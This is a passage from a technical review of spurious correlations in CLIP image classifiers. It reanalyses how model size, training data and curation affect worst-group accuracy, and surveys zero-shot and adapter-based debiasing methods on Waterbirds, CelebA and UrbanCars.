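CounterAnimal changes only the background. On UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues also report separate correlations by the cue that conflicts with the car:

| Images | Model size | Data size |
|---|---|---|
| both cues match | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| second object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| both cues conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

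Larger models do better almost as consistently when the background conflicts as when both cues match, which agrees with CounterAnimal. The benefit of size weakens only when the second object conflicts, and CounterAnimal has no such images.

All four correlations with model size are positive, so larger models tend to do slightly better even when both cues conflict. The correlation for worst-group accuracy (WGA) is 0.05, lower than any of the four. Sarridis and colleagues nevertheless suggest that larger models exploit context better, which helps them when the cues match and becomes unreliable when they conflict.

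The likely reason is that each row in the table combines urban and country cars, while WGA depends on the worse of the two. Suppose a small model gets 70% of both kinds of car right when both cues conflict, while a larger one gets 95% of the country cars but only 50% of the urban ones. The larger model's average is higher, at 72.5%, but its WGA is 20 points lower. This can happen because of how well the prompts for trucks and sedans fit the pictures, even if both models rely on context equally. The accuracies for all eight groups would show how often this happens.

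The prompts affect the result. When Sarridis and colleagues used the 80 ImageNet templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars WGA rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation between data size and WGA rose from 0.41 to 0.49. With 194 models, a correlation of 0.19 is statistically significant by the standard the paper applies elsewhere.

### Did larger models lose 4.2 points?

The 194 models differ in more than size, so a correlation across them can't isolate the effect of size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore also identified 11 sets of models that differ only in the size of the image encoder. The next table gives their WGA on UrbanCars in percent, ordered by encoder size, and the change from the smallest encoder to the largest.

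| Family and training data | Image size | Encoders | UrbanCars WGA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | L, H, g, bigG | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 | +5.6 |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 224 | L, H, bigG | 48.0, 26.8, 55.6 | +7.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 224 | L, H, bigG | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 | +5.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 336 | L, H, bigG | 58.4, 78.4, 58.4 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP 2 | 224 | H, bigG | 46.1, 52.0 | +5.9 |
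| CLIP, MetaCLIP 2 | 378 | H, bigG | 76.8, 31.2 | −45.6 |
| SigLIP, WebLI | 256 | B, L | 61.6, 36.8 | −24.8 |
| SigLIP, WebLI | 384 | B, L | 67.2, 56.8 | −10.4 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI | 256 | B, L, gopt | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 | −32.0 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI | 384 | B, L, gopt | 78.4, 38.4, 73.6 | −4.8 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI | 512 | B, L | 77.6, 52.0 | −25.6 |

Across the 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger model in the sets, the larger model's WGA was 4.2 points lower on average. It was higher in 12 pairs, lower in 13 and the same in one. On ImageNet, the larger model was better in 25 of the 26 pairs, by 2.6 points on average.

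The average fall of 4.2 points describes hardly any of these models. The nine SigLIP and SigLIP 2 pairs fell by an average of 14.9 points, while the other 17 rose by an average of 1.5. Counting every pair also gives the set of four LAION models six times the weight of a set of two. Comparing only the smallest and largest model in each set gives an average fall of 10.8 points, with a standard error of about 5.6. This is too uncertain to rule out no effect, and the standard error understates the uncertainty because several sets share training data.

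Sampling noise can't explain the large swings. Almost all the published worst-group accuracies are multiples of 0.4, which suggests 250 images per group and a standard error of about 3 points. The swings follow no clear pattern with encoder size. In MetaCLIP 2, the larger encoder is slightly better at 224 pixels but 46 points worse at 378. In SigLIP 2, the middle-sized encoder is the worst at both 256 and 384 pixels.

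Models in some sets may also differ in training length. *Large Scale OpenCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022) reports that the first LAION-2B ViT-g/14 trained for only about a third as many epochs as the L and H models. If the comparison includes that checkpoint, differences within its LAION set could reflect training length as well as size.

Size doesn't appear to help reliably on UrbanCars. On CelebA, the average change was −0.6 points, with 10 rises and 16 falls. This is weak evidence that larger models do worse there, because the change is well within the noise for a group of only 180 blond men.

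### More data

Data size had a correlation of 0.41 with UrbanCars WGA in the 2026 study, whereas more LAION data hardly helped on CounterAnimal. The 2026 study also includes much smaller training sets, which may explain the difference. Some of these sets come from CommonPool, which is available in several sizes. *DataComp* (2023) drew this pool from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed pairs with high scores for sexual content or duplication, but did not select for quality. The table shows the average, in percent, over the models trained on each size of pool.

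| Training pairs | ImageNet | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8 | 44.4 | 21.2 |
| 128 million | 23.8 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| 1 billion | 54.0 | 52.7 | 62.0 |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7 | 82.1 | 60.8 |

UrbanCars WGA improves by about 41 points as the training data grows to a billion pairs, then stops improving. The smallest models barely recognise anything, so their low WGA is weak evidence that they rely on shortcuts. LAION models follow the same pattern, averaging 60.3% with 400 million pairs and 62.2% with two billion. The two studies' results therefore largely agree for the amounts of data that most released CLIP models use. On CelebA, by contrast, most of the gain comes from the last increase in data, although the encoders may also differ between rows.

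The 194 models are also not fully independent evidence for the correlation, because they share only 24 training sets. Models with large training sets often use newer training methods as well.

### The 25 points credited to curation

Sarridis and colleagues' strongest claim is that data curation alone accounts for a 25-point difference in average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the researchers describe as unfiltered.

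However, the CommonCrawl-2.5B models are very probably MetaCLIP models, which are trained on curated data. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023) introduced MetaCLIP to try to reconstruct OpenAI's selection method. According to slides from GRAIL Workshops (2026), MetaCLIP follows the same two steps as OpenAI, using a list of about 500,000 terms from WordNet and Wikipedia and limiting the number of image-text pairs per term.

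This identification is based on names and accuracies. Hugging Face's *MetaCLIP model, huge-sized version, patch resolution 14* describes a checkpoint labelled "fullcc2.5b" as MetaCLIP applied to 2.5 billion Common Crawl data points. Sarridis and colleagues took all their models from the OpenCLIP repository, and Hugging Face's *Model card for vit_gigantic_patch14_clip_224.metaclip_2pt5b* lists an OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 with the dataset "MetaCLIP-2.5B".

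The ImageNet accuracies are close too. The CommonCrawl-2.5B models score 77.9% with ViT-L/14 and 80.9% with ViT-bigG/14, while the published MetaCLIP figures are 79.2% and 82.1%. A difference of about a point doesn't rule out a match, because the ViT-B/16 that Sarridis and colleagues do label as MetaCLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, is also 1.8 points below its published accuracy. Only the study's list of checkpoints could settle whether the CommonCrawl-2.5B models are MetaCLIP, but if they are, the 25-point gap is between two curated datasets.

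Even with correct labels, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of curation. DFNDR-2B comes from the MobileCLIP2 project, so its average mostly reflects that family of models, and it adds "dataset reinforcement" to the filtering. DFN-2B, which is filtered but not reinforced, averages 62.8%, almost the same as LAION-2B's 62.2%. DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both average 62.0%. These comparisons also mix architectures, so they don't show that filtering is useless.

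Comparing datasets with the same type of encoder is more informative. The next table puts the two studies together, again in percent and points.

| Training data | UrbanCars WGA, ViT-B/16 | UrbanCars WGA, ViT-B/32 | CounterAnimal drop, ViT-B/16 | CounterAnimal drop, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 51.2 | 29.6 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| LAION-400M | 66.4 | 52.0 | 20.9 | 30.2 |
| LAION-2B | 67.2 | 66.0 | 20.0 | 24.2 |
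| DataComp-1B | 61.2 | 70.4 | 16.1 | 22.2 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2 | 54.4 | – | – |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8 | 69.2 | – | – |

CommonCrawl-2.5B is among the best datasets on UrbanCars with base-size encoders. Its average is low because of the three larger encoders, so the average reflects the erratic results for size as much as the data. OpenAI's data do better than LAION-2B on CounterAnimal but much worse on UrbanCars, so how well a dataset does can depend on the cue being tested.

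The DataComp figures on UrbanCars need some caution. Its ViT-B/16 has a lower ImageNet accuracy than its ViT-B/32 (68.3% against 72.8%), which suggests that the study averaged in weaker checkpoints. DataComp is also the only one of seven comparisons between the two models in which the smaller patches of ViT-B/16 did not give a higher WGA on UrbanCars. The average gain over all seven was 6.8 points.

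The best support for filtering on UrbanCars comes from ViT-H/14, which has a worst-group accuracy of 84.8% when trained on DFN-5B and 48.8% when trained on LAION-2B. On CounterAnimal, its accuracy drops by 9.4 points with DFN-5B and 12.6 with LAION-2B. According to *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025), a network trained on 357 million human-verified pairs selected DFN-5B from 42 billion candidates. But a ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B reaches 78.4% on UrbanCars without this selection, so a single pair of ViT-H/14 models can't establish how much the filter contributes.

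None of these filters is designed to select objects on unusual backgrounds, such as ducks away from water. They favor pairs whose text fits the image, or balance how often each subject appears. In the linear model of Xue and colleagues, captions that describe the object in more detail would help, but a filter that keeps only typical pictures could strengthen the correlation between object and background. Some filters may also favor images that resemble the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that DataComp's creators used CLIP similarity to find ImageNet-like images, and all of CounterAnimal's classes come from ImageNet. To separate these effects, one could train the same encoder on a filtered subset and a random subset of the same size, both drawn from one pool, and count how often each object appears on each background in both.

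## Can the gaps be reduced without training on labelled images?

Several methods reduce a frozen CLIP model's accuracy gaps between groups without fitting any weights to labelled images. They edit the embeddings, remove parts of the image encoder or change the background in the picture. On Waterbirds, most of them raise the worst-group accuracy (WGA) of ViT-L/14 from 32–48% to 59–79%. All of them need some information about the task, usually the name of the spurious feature. The highest score also requires the true background of every test image.

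### Editing embeddings along a text direction

If the text embedding of "a photo with a water background" points in the direction that represents water, one can remove that direction before comparing images with class prompts. In 2023 Chuang and colleagues did this to the text embeddings. Let the columns of $V$ be the embeddings of prompts for the spurious feature. Each class embedding $w$ then becomes

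$$w'=Pw,\qquad P=I-V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

which is at right angles to all the spurious prompts. A second version of the method, Orth-Cali, adds a regularisation term when computing the projection.

RoboShot, which Adila and colleagues published in 2024, projects the image embeddings instead. A language model suggests spurious features for the task, and RoboShot removes the direction $v$ of each:

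$$x'=x-\frac{v\cdot x}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

It also strengthens directions that the language model describes as helpful. Projecting the same spurious directions out of either the text or the image embeddings gives the same dot products, because $(Pw)\cdot x=w\cdot(Px)$. The predictions can still differ if one rescales the projected prompts to length one, since this multiplies each class's score by a different factor.

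An embedding with two coordinates shows how a projection works. The first coordinate is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is 2 for a water background and −2 for a land background. Suppose the difference between the class embeddings, $w_{\text{waterbird}}-w_{\text{landbird}}$, is $d=(1,\,0.8)$. A waterbird on land is $x=(1,-2)$ and has a margin of $d\cdot x=1-1.6=-0.6$, so CLIP classifies it as a landbird. Projecting out the pure background direction $(0,1)$ leaves $(1,0)$, which has a margin of 1, so CLIP now classifies it as a waterbird.

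If the text direction for water also contains some "waterbird", the projection can remove too much of the bird. With $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, a waterbird on water has $v\cdot x=2.2$, and the projection leaves $(1,2)-2.2\,(0.6,0.8)=(-0.32,\,0.24)$. The margin falls from 2.6 to −0.13, so the image is now misclassified.

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, replace the projection by a translation. Their method, TIE, subtracts the same vector from every image with the same background $a$:

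$$x'=x-\lambda_a v_a,\qquad \lambda_a=E[\,v_a\cdot x\mid a\,]$$

Here $v_a$ is the text embedding of the background, scaled to length one, and $\lambda_a$ is the average of $v_a\cdot x$ over all images with that background. TIE requires knowing the true background of each image, but a variant called TIE\* infers it by zero-shot classification.

The next table continues the example with equal numbers of both birds on each background. For simplicity, water and land share the contaminated direction $v$, so $\lambda$ is 1.6 for water and −1.6 for land. A positive margin means the image is classified as "waterbird".

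| Image | Original margin | Pure direction projected out | Contaminated direction projected out | Translation along contaminated direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | 2.6 | 1 | −0.13 | 0.62 |
| waterbird on land | −0.6 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.38 |
| landbird on land | −2.6 | −1 | 0.13 | −0.62 |
| landbird on water | 0.6 | −1 | −0.64 | −1.38 |

The translation gets all four images right because it preserves the differences between birds on the same background. But the result depends on the mix of birds. If every bird on water were a waterbird, $\lambda$ would be 2.2 for water, and the translation would make the same error as the projection. The Waterbirds test set suits TIE well because half of each class appears on each background.

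With two classes, TIE is equivalent to using a separate threshold for each background. It answers "waterbird" if

$$d\cdot x>\lambda_a\,(d\cdot v_a)$$

The right-hand side is the same for all images with a given background, so TIE never changes how CLIP ranks those images against each other.

### Removing parts of the image encoder

The output of a Vision Transformer is a sum of contributions from its attention heads and other components, and some of these respond mainly to places. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, scored each component by how closely its contribution follows the whole embedding along text directions such as "sea", "forest" and "desert". They selected ten components associated with location but not with birds, and replaced the output of each with its average over the dataset, which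 removed any information about the individual image from those components.

In their 2024 experiment, this raised the WGA of a LAION-trained CLIP ViT-B/16 from 50.7% to 74.4%. It also helped all five models without language supervision. For example, WGA rose from 73.3% to 81.5% for DeiT, which learned from ImageNet labels, and from 80.0% to 91.1% for DINO, which learned from images alone. DINOv2 had little room to improve and went from 96.7% to 97.8%. Removable location components are therefore not peculiar to language supervision. (The starting values are not a fair comparison, because models without a text encoder need a different kind of classifier.)

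Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, made smaller cuts within the attention heads. Each head has a matrix that determines what information it passes on, and their method, SITH, splits this matrix into singular vectors:

$$W_{VO}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

The head reads information along $u_i$ and writes it along $v_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. SITH describes each of the 4,096 output directions in the last four layers of a ViT-L/14 with five concepts from a large dictionary. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how closely the concepts relate to "background" or "location", and SITH sets $\sigma_i$ to zero for directions rated 3 or more.

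This raised WGA from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing whole heads with an earlier method, TextSpan, gave 68.0%, so the finer cuts added only 2.6 points. Gentile and colleagues call SITH data-free. It uses no Waterbirds images to choose the cuts, but it does use the average embedding of a collection of web images to match the singular vectors with text.

In the third approach, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*) switched off features that a sparse autoencoder found in CLIP ViT-B/32. They chose features that were more active in training images with the spurious feature than in those without it, and used validation images with group labels to tune how large the difference had to be.

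The gains on Waterbirds were small. At the best layer, worst-group accuracy (WGA) rose from 22.4% to 24.6%, or from 144 to 158 correct answers among 642 images. WGA didn't change in seven of the twelve layers. When Joseph and colleagues allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%, the best WGA was 36.6%.

The way they chose the features may explain this. In the standard Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with under 2% of those on land. Features that are more active in the water images can therefore represent the birds as well as the water. Choosing features on a set with groups of equal size would avoid this.

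The same method worked better against misleading words in pictures, where the researchers could compare each image with a copy that had a word added. Switching off about 1% of the features raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on one test set and by 4 to 6 points on two others. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

### Changing the background in the picture

SegDebias, the method of Wu and Cai, leaves the encoder and the prompts alone and changes the image:

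1. The user names the part of the picture that defines the class, such as "bird" or "hair".
2. A detector and a segmentation model find that part.
3. An optimiser adjusts the rest of the picture until its similarities to the class prompts differ by less than 0.001.
4. SegDebias puts the original bird or hair back and gives the result to CLIP.

The method doesn't require the user to know what the spurious feature is, but the class must depend on a part of the image that a segmentation model can isolate. It raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds from 45.3% to 71.6%, and average accuracy from 84.4% to 88.2%. With smaller encoders, it raised worst-group accuracy by about 10 points but lowered average accuracy by 5.0 points for ViT-B/16 and 8.0 points for ViT-B/32.

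### Before and after

The table compares WGA in percent before and after each repair. It gives the prompts where the papers report them with their results. "One per class" means prompts such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a celebrity with blond hair". Lu and colleagues ran RoboShot and their Orth-Cali baseline themselves, and Wu and Cai report their own figures for the two projection methods.

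| Method | Results from | Checkpoint | Prompts | Waterbirds | CelebA | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboShot | Lu and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | one per class | 31.9 → 45.2 | 73.4 → 82.6 | name of spurious feature |
| Orth-Cali | Lu and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | one per class | 31.9 → 58.6 | 73.4 → 77.7 | name of spurious feature |
| TIE\* | Lu and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | one per class | 31.9 → 61.6 | 73.4 → 82.0 | name of spurious feature |
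| TIE | Lu and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | one per class | 31.9 → 78.8 | 73.4 → 84.6 | its name and its true value for each test image |
| Text projection | Wu and Cai | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | one per class | 45.3 → 61.4 | 72.8 → 71.1 | name of spurious feature |
| Orth-Cali | Wu and Cai | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | one per class | 45.3 → 68.8 | 72.8 → 76.1 | name of spurious feature |
| SegDebias | Wu and Cai | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | one per class | 45.3 → 71.6 | 72.8 → 81.6 | name of the part that defines the class |
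| SITH | Gentile and colleagues | LAION-2B ViT-L/14 | – | 47.9 → 70.6 | – | kind of spurious feature |
| Component removal | Balasubramanian and colleagues | LAION-2B ViT-B/16 | – | 50.7 → 74.4 (rebuilt dataset) | – | kind of spurious feature, names of places |
| Autoencoder features | Joseph and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | one per class | 22.4 → 24.6 | 77.8 → 81.1 (gender task) | its value in training images, group labels for settings |

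Comparisons between methods are safest within a single paper, because zero-shot baselines vary from paper to paper. Orth-Cali's final scores on Waterbirds also differ by 10 points between the first two papers.

Knowing the true background helps on Waterbirds, where TIE scores 17 points higher than TIE\*. The difference on CelebA is less than 3 points, probably because CLIP recognises gender more reliably than Waterbirds backgrounds. Lu and colleagues also trained a small ResNet to recognise the backgrounds. With its predictions, TIE did almost as well as with the true backgrounds, but the ResNet had to be trained on 1,000 images with labelled backgrounds.

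No method is best on every encoder. On CLIP RN50, Orth-Cali raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 35.4% to 64.8%, and TIE raised it to 53.0%. TIE\* lowered it to 34.1%, and RoboShot to 26.6%.

Results outside the two standard datasets are also mixed. In photographs of skin lesions, where color patches are a spurious sign of a benign lesion, TIE raised the WGA of a biomedical CLIP model from 42.2% to 65.9%, while Orth-Cali halved it to 21.4%. On satellite images of 62 kinds of place in five world regions, TIE raised WGA only from 18.1% to 20.2%. A reported gain from 44.8% to 52.2% on chest X-rays is weak evidence because these percentages match counts of only 13 out of 29 and 12 out of 23 images.

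### Was the bird there all along?

If removing background information raises WGA, this suggests that the embedding already contained information about the bird but the background outweighed it. WGA could also rise if the class names fit the classes poorly and the edit happened to shift all scores towards the neglected class.

Two of the experiments help separate these explanations. When Gentile and colleagues removed the same number of singular vectors at random, WGA fell from 47.9% to 45.1%, so the gain from SITH depends on which vectors it removes. The component experiment is stronger evidence. Before the embeddings are rescaled, replacing a component's output with its average leaves the average margin over the dataset unchanged, so the 24-point gain can't come from a general shift towards one class.

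Balasubramanian and colleagues also rebuilt Waterbirds, leaving out background photographs that already contained birds. CLIP's zero-shot worst-group accuracy was still only 50.7%, close to the 51.3% that Zaazou and Thomas reported for the same architecture on the standard dataset. Birds in the backgrounds are therefore unlikely to be a major cause of the zero-shot gap.

TIE supports the same conclusion. It reached at least 78.8% accuracy in every group by changing only the threshold for each background. CLIP's original prompts must therefore already rank most waterbirds above most landbirds with the same background. But this doesn't show that the background caused all the original errors, because the new thresholds can also correct a general preference for one class name.

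The simplest test is to remove the background and see whether CLIP recognises the bird. When Wu and Cai did this with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% to only 56.5%, well below SegDebias's 71.6%. At first sight, this suggests that the core feature is weak.

However, average accuracy in this test was 88.9%. Each landbird group makes up 39% of the test images, so if one of them had scored 56.5%, the average could not have exceeded about 83%. The worst group must therefore be waterbirds. Without backgrounds, both waterbird groups should score about the same, which would put landbirds at about 98%. CLIP apparently tends to call a cut-out bird a landbird because of the class names or the blank surroundings rather than water or forests.

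The choice of replacement background also affects accuracy. With the same bird pixels, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% when noise filled the background, 64.3% when Wu and Cai pasted the bird onto a random noisy background, and 71.6% with SegDebias. Part of SegDebias's gain may therefore come from choosing a background that doesn't favor either class name.

CLIP reached a worst-group accuracy of 96.0% on Waterbirds when Rubinstein and colleagues used grey backgrounds, enlarged birds and species names. This suggests that the embedding of a clearly visible bird contains enough information to classify nearly every image. The usual backgrounds and the prompts "waterbird" and "landbird" both keep CLIP from making good use of that information.

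### Why hair color is harder to separate from gender

In Waterbirds, the bird and the background occupy different pixels. But in CelebA, gender shows in the length and style of the hair as well as in the face, so even a perfect hair mask leaves some information about gender in the picture. The directions for hair color and gender may also overlap in the embedding, in which case projecting out gender removes some of the information about hair color.

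Projection has had mixed results on CelebA. In Wu and Cai's tests, text projection lowered WGA from 72.8% to 71.1%, a difference of only three images if the worst group was the 180 blond men. In Lu and colleagues' tests, every method in the table raised WGA. Removing gender information is therefore not always harmful, but the gains are harder to interpret than on Waterbirds.

TIE, for instance, raised average accuracy on CelebA from 81.2% to 86.2% and WGA from 73.4% to 84.6%. Blond people are too few to account for the whole 5-point gain in average accuracy, since every group was already at 73.4% or more. Some of the gain must therefore come from people without blond hair whom CLIP had called blond. TIE sets separate thresholds for men and women, but both may simply have corrected a tendency to label too many people blond. Applying the same shift to everyone would test this. If WGA rose by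 as much, the gain would not be evidence of gender bias.

SegDebias raised worst-group accuracy by 8.8 points but lowered average accuracy from 87.6% to 85.1%. Wu and Cai attribute the drop to a test set in which 49% of the people are blond women. According to the dataset's metadata, blond women make up 12% and women without blond hair make up 49%, so Wu and Cai seem to have confused the two groups.

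The CelebA result for autoencoder features comes from the reverse task, predicting gender with blond hair as the spurious feature. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 180 images per group, so the rise from 77.8% to 81.1% would mean six more images classified correctly.

### When the text direction is contaminated

All the edits along text directions depend on a prompt such as "water background" picking out only the background. Dai and Joshi (2024) found that CLIP's prompt for a camel matches deserts without camels, which gives reason to doubt this. Background prompts may likewise contain objects, and projecting them out can then remove part of the core feature, as in the two-dimensional example.

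The wording of the spurious prompt makes a large difference. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, Orth-Cali's worst-group accuracy ranged from 55.0% to 67.1% across three templates for the same backgrounds, and RoboShot's ranged from 44.4% to 54.4%. TIE's stayed between 69.6% and 71.4%, which is consistent with TIE depending less on an exact direction. TIE\*'s ranged from 56.1% to 67.6%, probably because TIE\* also uses these prompts to predict the backgrounds.

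Lu and colleagues suspect that the text and image directions for the same background are misaligned in RN50, which would explain TIE's weaker results there. For ViT-B and ViT-L, they found that waterbird and landbird images with the same background did not differ significantly in how strongly they matched the background prompt. A difference would probably have appeared if the prompt contained much bird information, though the result doesn't prove that it contains none. On these encoders, the class prompts may be more contaminated than the background prompts.

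To remove background concepts, Zhao and colleagues instead found the directions from images and used text only to name them. This avoids errors in the text embeddings, but directions found from images can also mix birds with backgrounds if the two are correlated in those images.

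## Which methods close the gaps with the image encoder frozen?

With labelled training images, a small module on top of a frozen CLIP encoder can raise worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds to roughly 75–90%. Ordinary training on the biased images gives a much lower WGA. The successful methods counteract the spurious correlation, mostly by finding training images where it doesn't hold or by using the name of the spurious feature.

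### Learning from mistakes

An adapter is a small network that transforms the embeddings of a frozen encoder. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, used adapters with two layers, which turn an image embedding $u$ into

$$f(u)=W_2^\top\max(0,\,W_1^\top u)$$

The classifier then compares $f(u)$ with the usual text embeddings of the class prompts. Training changes only $W_1$ and $W_2$. For CLIP RN50, the adapter has 263,424 parameters, about 1% as many as a ResNet-50.

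With ordinary ERM training, such an adapter raised the WGA of RN50 on Waterbirds from 36.6% to 60.8% in 2022, but lowered it on CelebA from 74.0% to 36.1%. Zhang and Ré noticed that low WGA went along with large distances between images of the same class from different groups. Their contrastive adapter therefore has a second loss that pulls such images together:

1. Classify all training images zero-shot.
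2. Take an image that CLIP misclassified as the anchor $u$.
3. Choose $P$ images of the same class that CLIP classified correctly (the positives $p$) and the images of other classes closest to the anchor (the negatives $m$).
4. Train the adapter to move the anchor towards the positives and away from the negatives.

With $\hat f$ for the adapter's output scaled to length one and $\tau$ for a temperature, the loss is

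$$L=-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\log\frac{e^{\hat f(u)\cdot\hat f(p)/\tau}}{e^{\hat f(u)\cdot\hat f(p)/\tau}+\sum_{m}e^{\hat f(u)\cdot\hat f(m)/\tau}}$$

Suppose the anchor is a waterbird in a forest, with a similarity of 0.6 to a waterbird on a lake and 0.7 to a landbird in a forest. At $\tau=0.1$ the fraction is 0.27. If the adapter raises the first similarity to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.95.

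Training also uses the ordinary classification loss, with the misclassified images repeated until they make up half of each batch. It requires class labels but no group labels. When the groups are balanced, adding the contrastive loss can lower WGA. On Living-17, where the groups are subtypes of animals, the ordinary adapter for RN50 had a WGA of 70.7% and the contrastive one 62.0%.

Zero-shot mistakes are an imprecise guide to minority groups, because CLIP also makes mistakes for other reasons, such as badly fitting class names. You and colleagues used the mistakes of a tuned model instead in their 2024 method, contrastive feature recalibration. They first train CLIP's image projection layer, which maps the encoder's internal features into the space shared with text, by ERM on the biased images. The training images that this model still gets wrong become the anchors. (The paper's introduction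 attributes these mistakes to the pretrained CLIP, but its appendix clearly describes the tuned model.)

The second stage trains the projection layer with a loss similar to the one used for contrastive adapters, but the positives also include a running estimate of the class centre, computed from correctly classified images. The best version picks its negatives at random. Another loss term covers the whole training set and raises the similarity between images of the same class while lowering it between images of different classes. Without this term, WGA on Waterbirds fell from 76.9% to 69.7% for RN50 but only from 88.2% to 87.1% for ViT-L/14.

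All layers before the projection stay frozen. For RN50, however, the trained part takes a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors and outputs a single embedding, so it must include the step that pools the grid, which means the encoder is not completely frozen.

### Naming the spurious feature

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned only the projection layers in 2023. These must include the text encoder's projection, because some of the losses contain nothing but text embeddings and would otherwise have no effect. Each loss that they add to CLIP's own has the form

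$$L=-E\left[\log\frac{e^{a_i\cdot a_p/\tau}}{\sum_{p'}e^{a_i\cdot a_{p'}/\tau}+\sum_{q}e^{a_i\cdot a_q/\tau}}\right]$$

where the embeddings $a_p$ and $a_{p'}$ belong to the same set as $a_i$, and $a_q$ belongs to another set. Two of these losses separate the classes, one for images and one for texts. A third separates examples by the spurious feature and also comes in two versions. The image version needs to know the background of every training image, while the text version needs only a description of the spurious feature.

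On Waterbirds, the text version raised RN50's worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 77.5%, compared with 54.4% for ERM. But fine-tuning the same layers with CLIP's own loss and class-name prompts gave 77.1%, and with ViT-L/14 both methods reached 89.7%. Naming the background therefore added almost nothing to worst-group accuracy, though it raised RN50's average accuracy from 81.3% to 84.7%.

The named feature had a larger effect on heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction. Yang and colleagues compared how well the map for the true class and the map for the other class overlapped with the bird:

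$$\text{AIoU}=\frac{\text{overlap}_{\text{true}}}{\text{overlap}_{\text{true}}+\text{overlap}_{\text{other}}}$$

A score of 0.5 means both maps fit the bird equally well. In RN50's worst group, the score was 0.13 after fine-tuning with CLIP's loss, 0.50 with the text version and 0.59 with the image version. With the text version, ViT-L/14's score rose only from 0.70 to 0.71. Heat maps are an imperfect guide to what a model uses, but the RN50 scores suggest two models with the same WGA can rely on different parts of the image.

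The method depends on CLIP's ability to match the description to the right part of the image. Yang and colleagues expect this to work well for words such as "water" or "baby" but less well for specialised features. When they fine-tuned RN50 to tell pacifiers from water bottles, accuracy on pacifiers without a baby rose from 30.8% to at least 96%, but ERM did just as well.

Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, use the name of the spurious feature to guess the groups. CLIP classifies the background of each training image zero-shot, and these guesses $S$ take the place of background labels. For the bird classes $Y$, the method can use either real labels or CLIP's own predictions, which it refines during training. It then looks for two functions, one that maps image embeddings to new embeddings $Z_I$ and one that maps text embeddings to $Z_T$, that maximise

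$$D(Z_I,Y)-\tau_I D(Z_I,S)+D(Z_T,Y)-\tau_T D(Z_T,S)+\tau_z D(Z_I,Z_T)$$

Here $D$ measures statistical dependence as a sum of squared covariances. The objective rewards information about the bird, penalises information about the background and keeps images aligned with texts.

The penalty is needed because the bird and the background have a correlation of 0.87 in the Waterbirds training set. If we scale everything to variance one for simplicity, an image embedding that contains only the bird scores 1 on the first term, and one that contains only the background still scores $0.87^2$, or about 0.75. With the weight of 0.7 that Dehdashtian and colleagues chose for Waterbirds, the penalty reduces these scores to 0.47 and 0.05. Even a perfect bird detector therefore loses about half its score, but a background detector loses over 90%.

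Both functions are kernel methods, which can represent nonlinear relationships. When one is fixed, the best choice for the other can be computed exactly, so the algorithm alternates between solving for each. The encoders stay frozen, and training on Waterbirds took 32 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for a contrastive adapter.

### Why ResNet-50 gains less from FairerCLIP

With class labels, FairerCLIP raised WGA on Waterbirds by 40.7 points for ViT-L/14, from 45.3% to 86.0%, and by 35.8 points for RN50, from 39.6% to 75.4%. On CelebA, it raised WGA by 12.4 points for ViT-L/14 and 5.6 points for RN50. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to the information in their embeddings. On Waterbirds, the embeddings' dependence on the bird class was 0.18 for ViT-L/14 and 0.14 for RN50, and their dependence on the background was 0.24 and 0.38, respectively.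 RN50's embeddings thus seem to contain less information about the core feature and more about the spurious one.

This explains only part of the shortfall. A second measure of dependence also showed less class information in RN50, but almost the same background information in both encoders. In the same paper, contrastive adapters reached a WGA of 82.5% with RN50, so RN50's embeddings contain enough information about the bird to do better than FairerCLIP did. FairerCLIP's penalty may remove some information about the bird along with the background, which would reduce accuracy more when the embeddings contain less of it.

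Without class labels, RN50 gained slightly more on Waterbirds than ViT-L/14 did (35.2 points versus 32.8). Using real labels added another 7.9 points for ViT-L/14 but only 0.6 for RN50.

### Making a biased model on purpose

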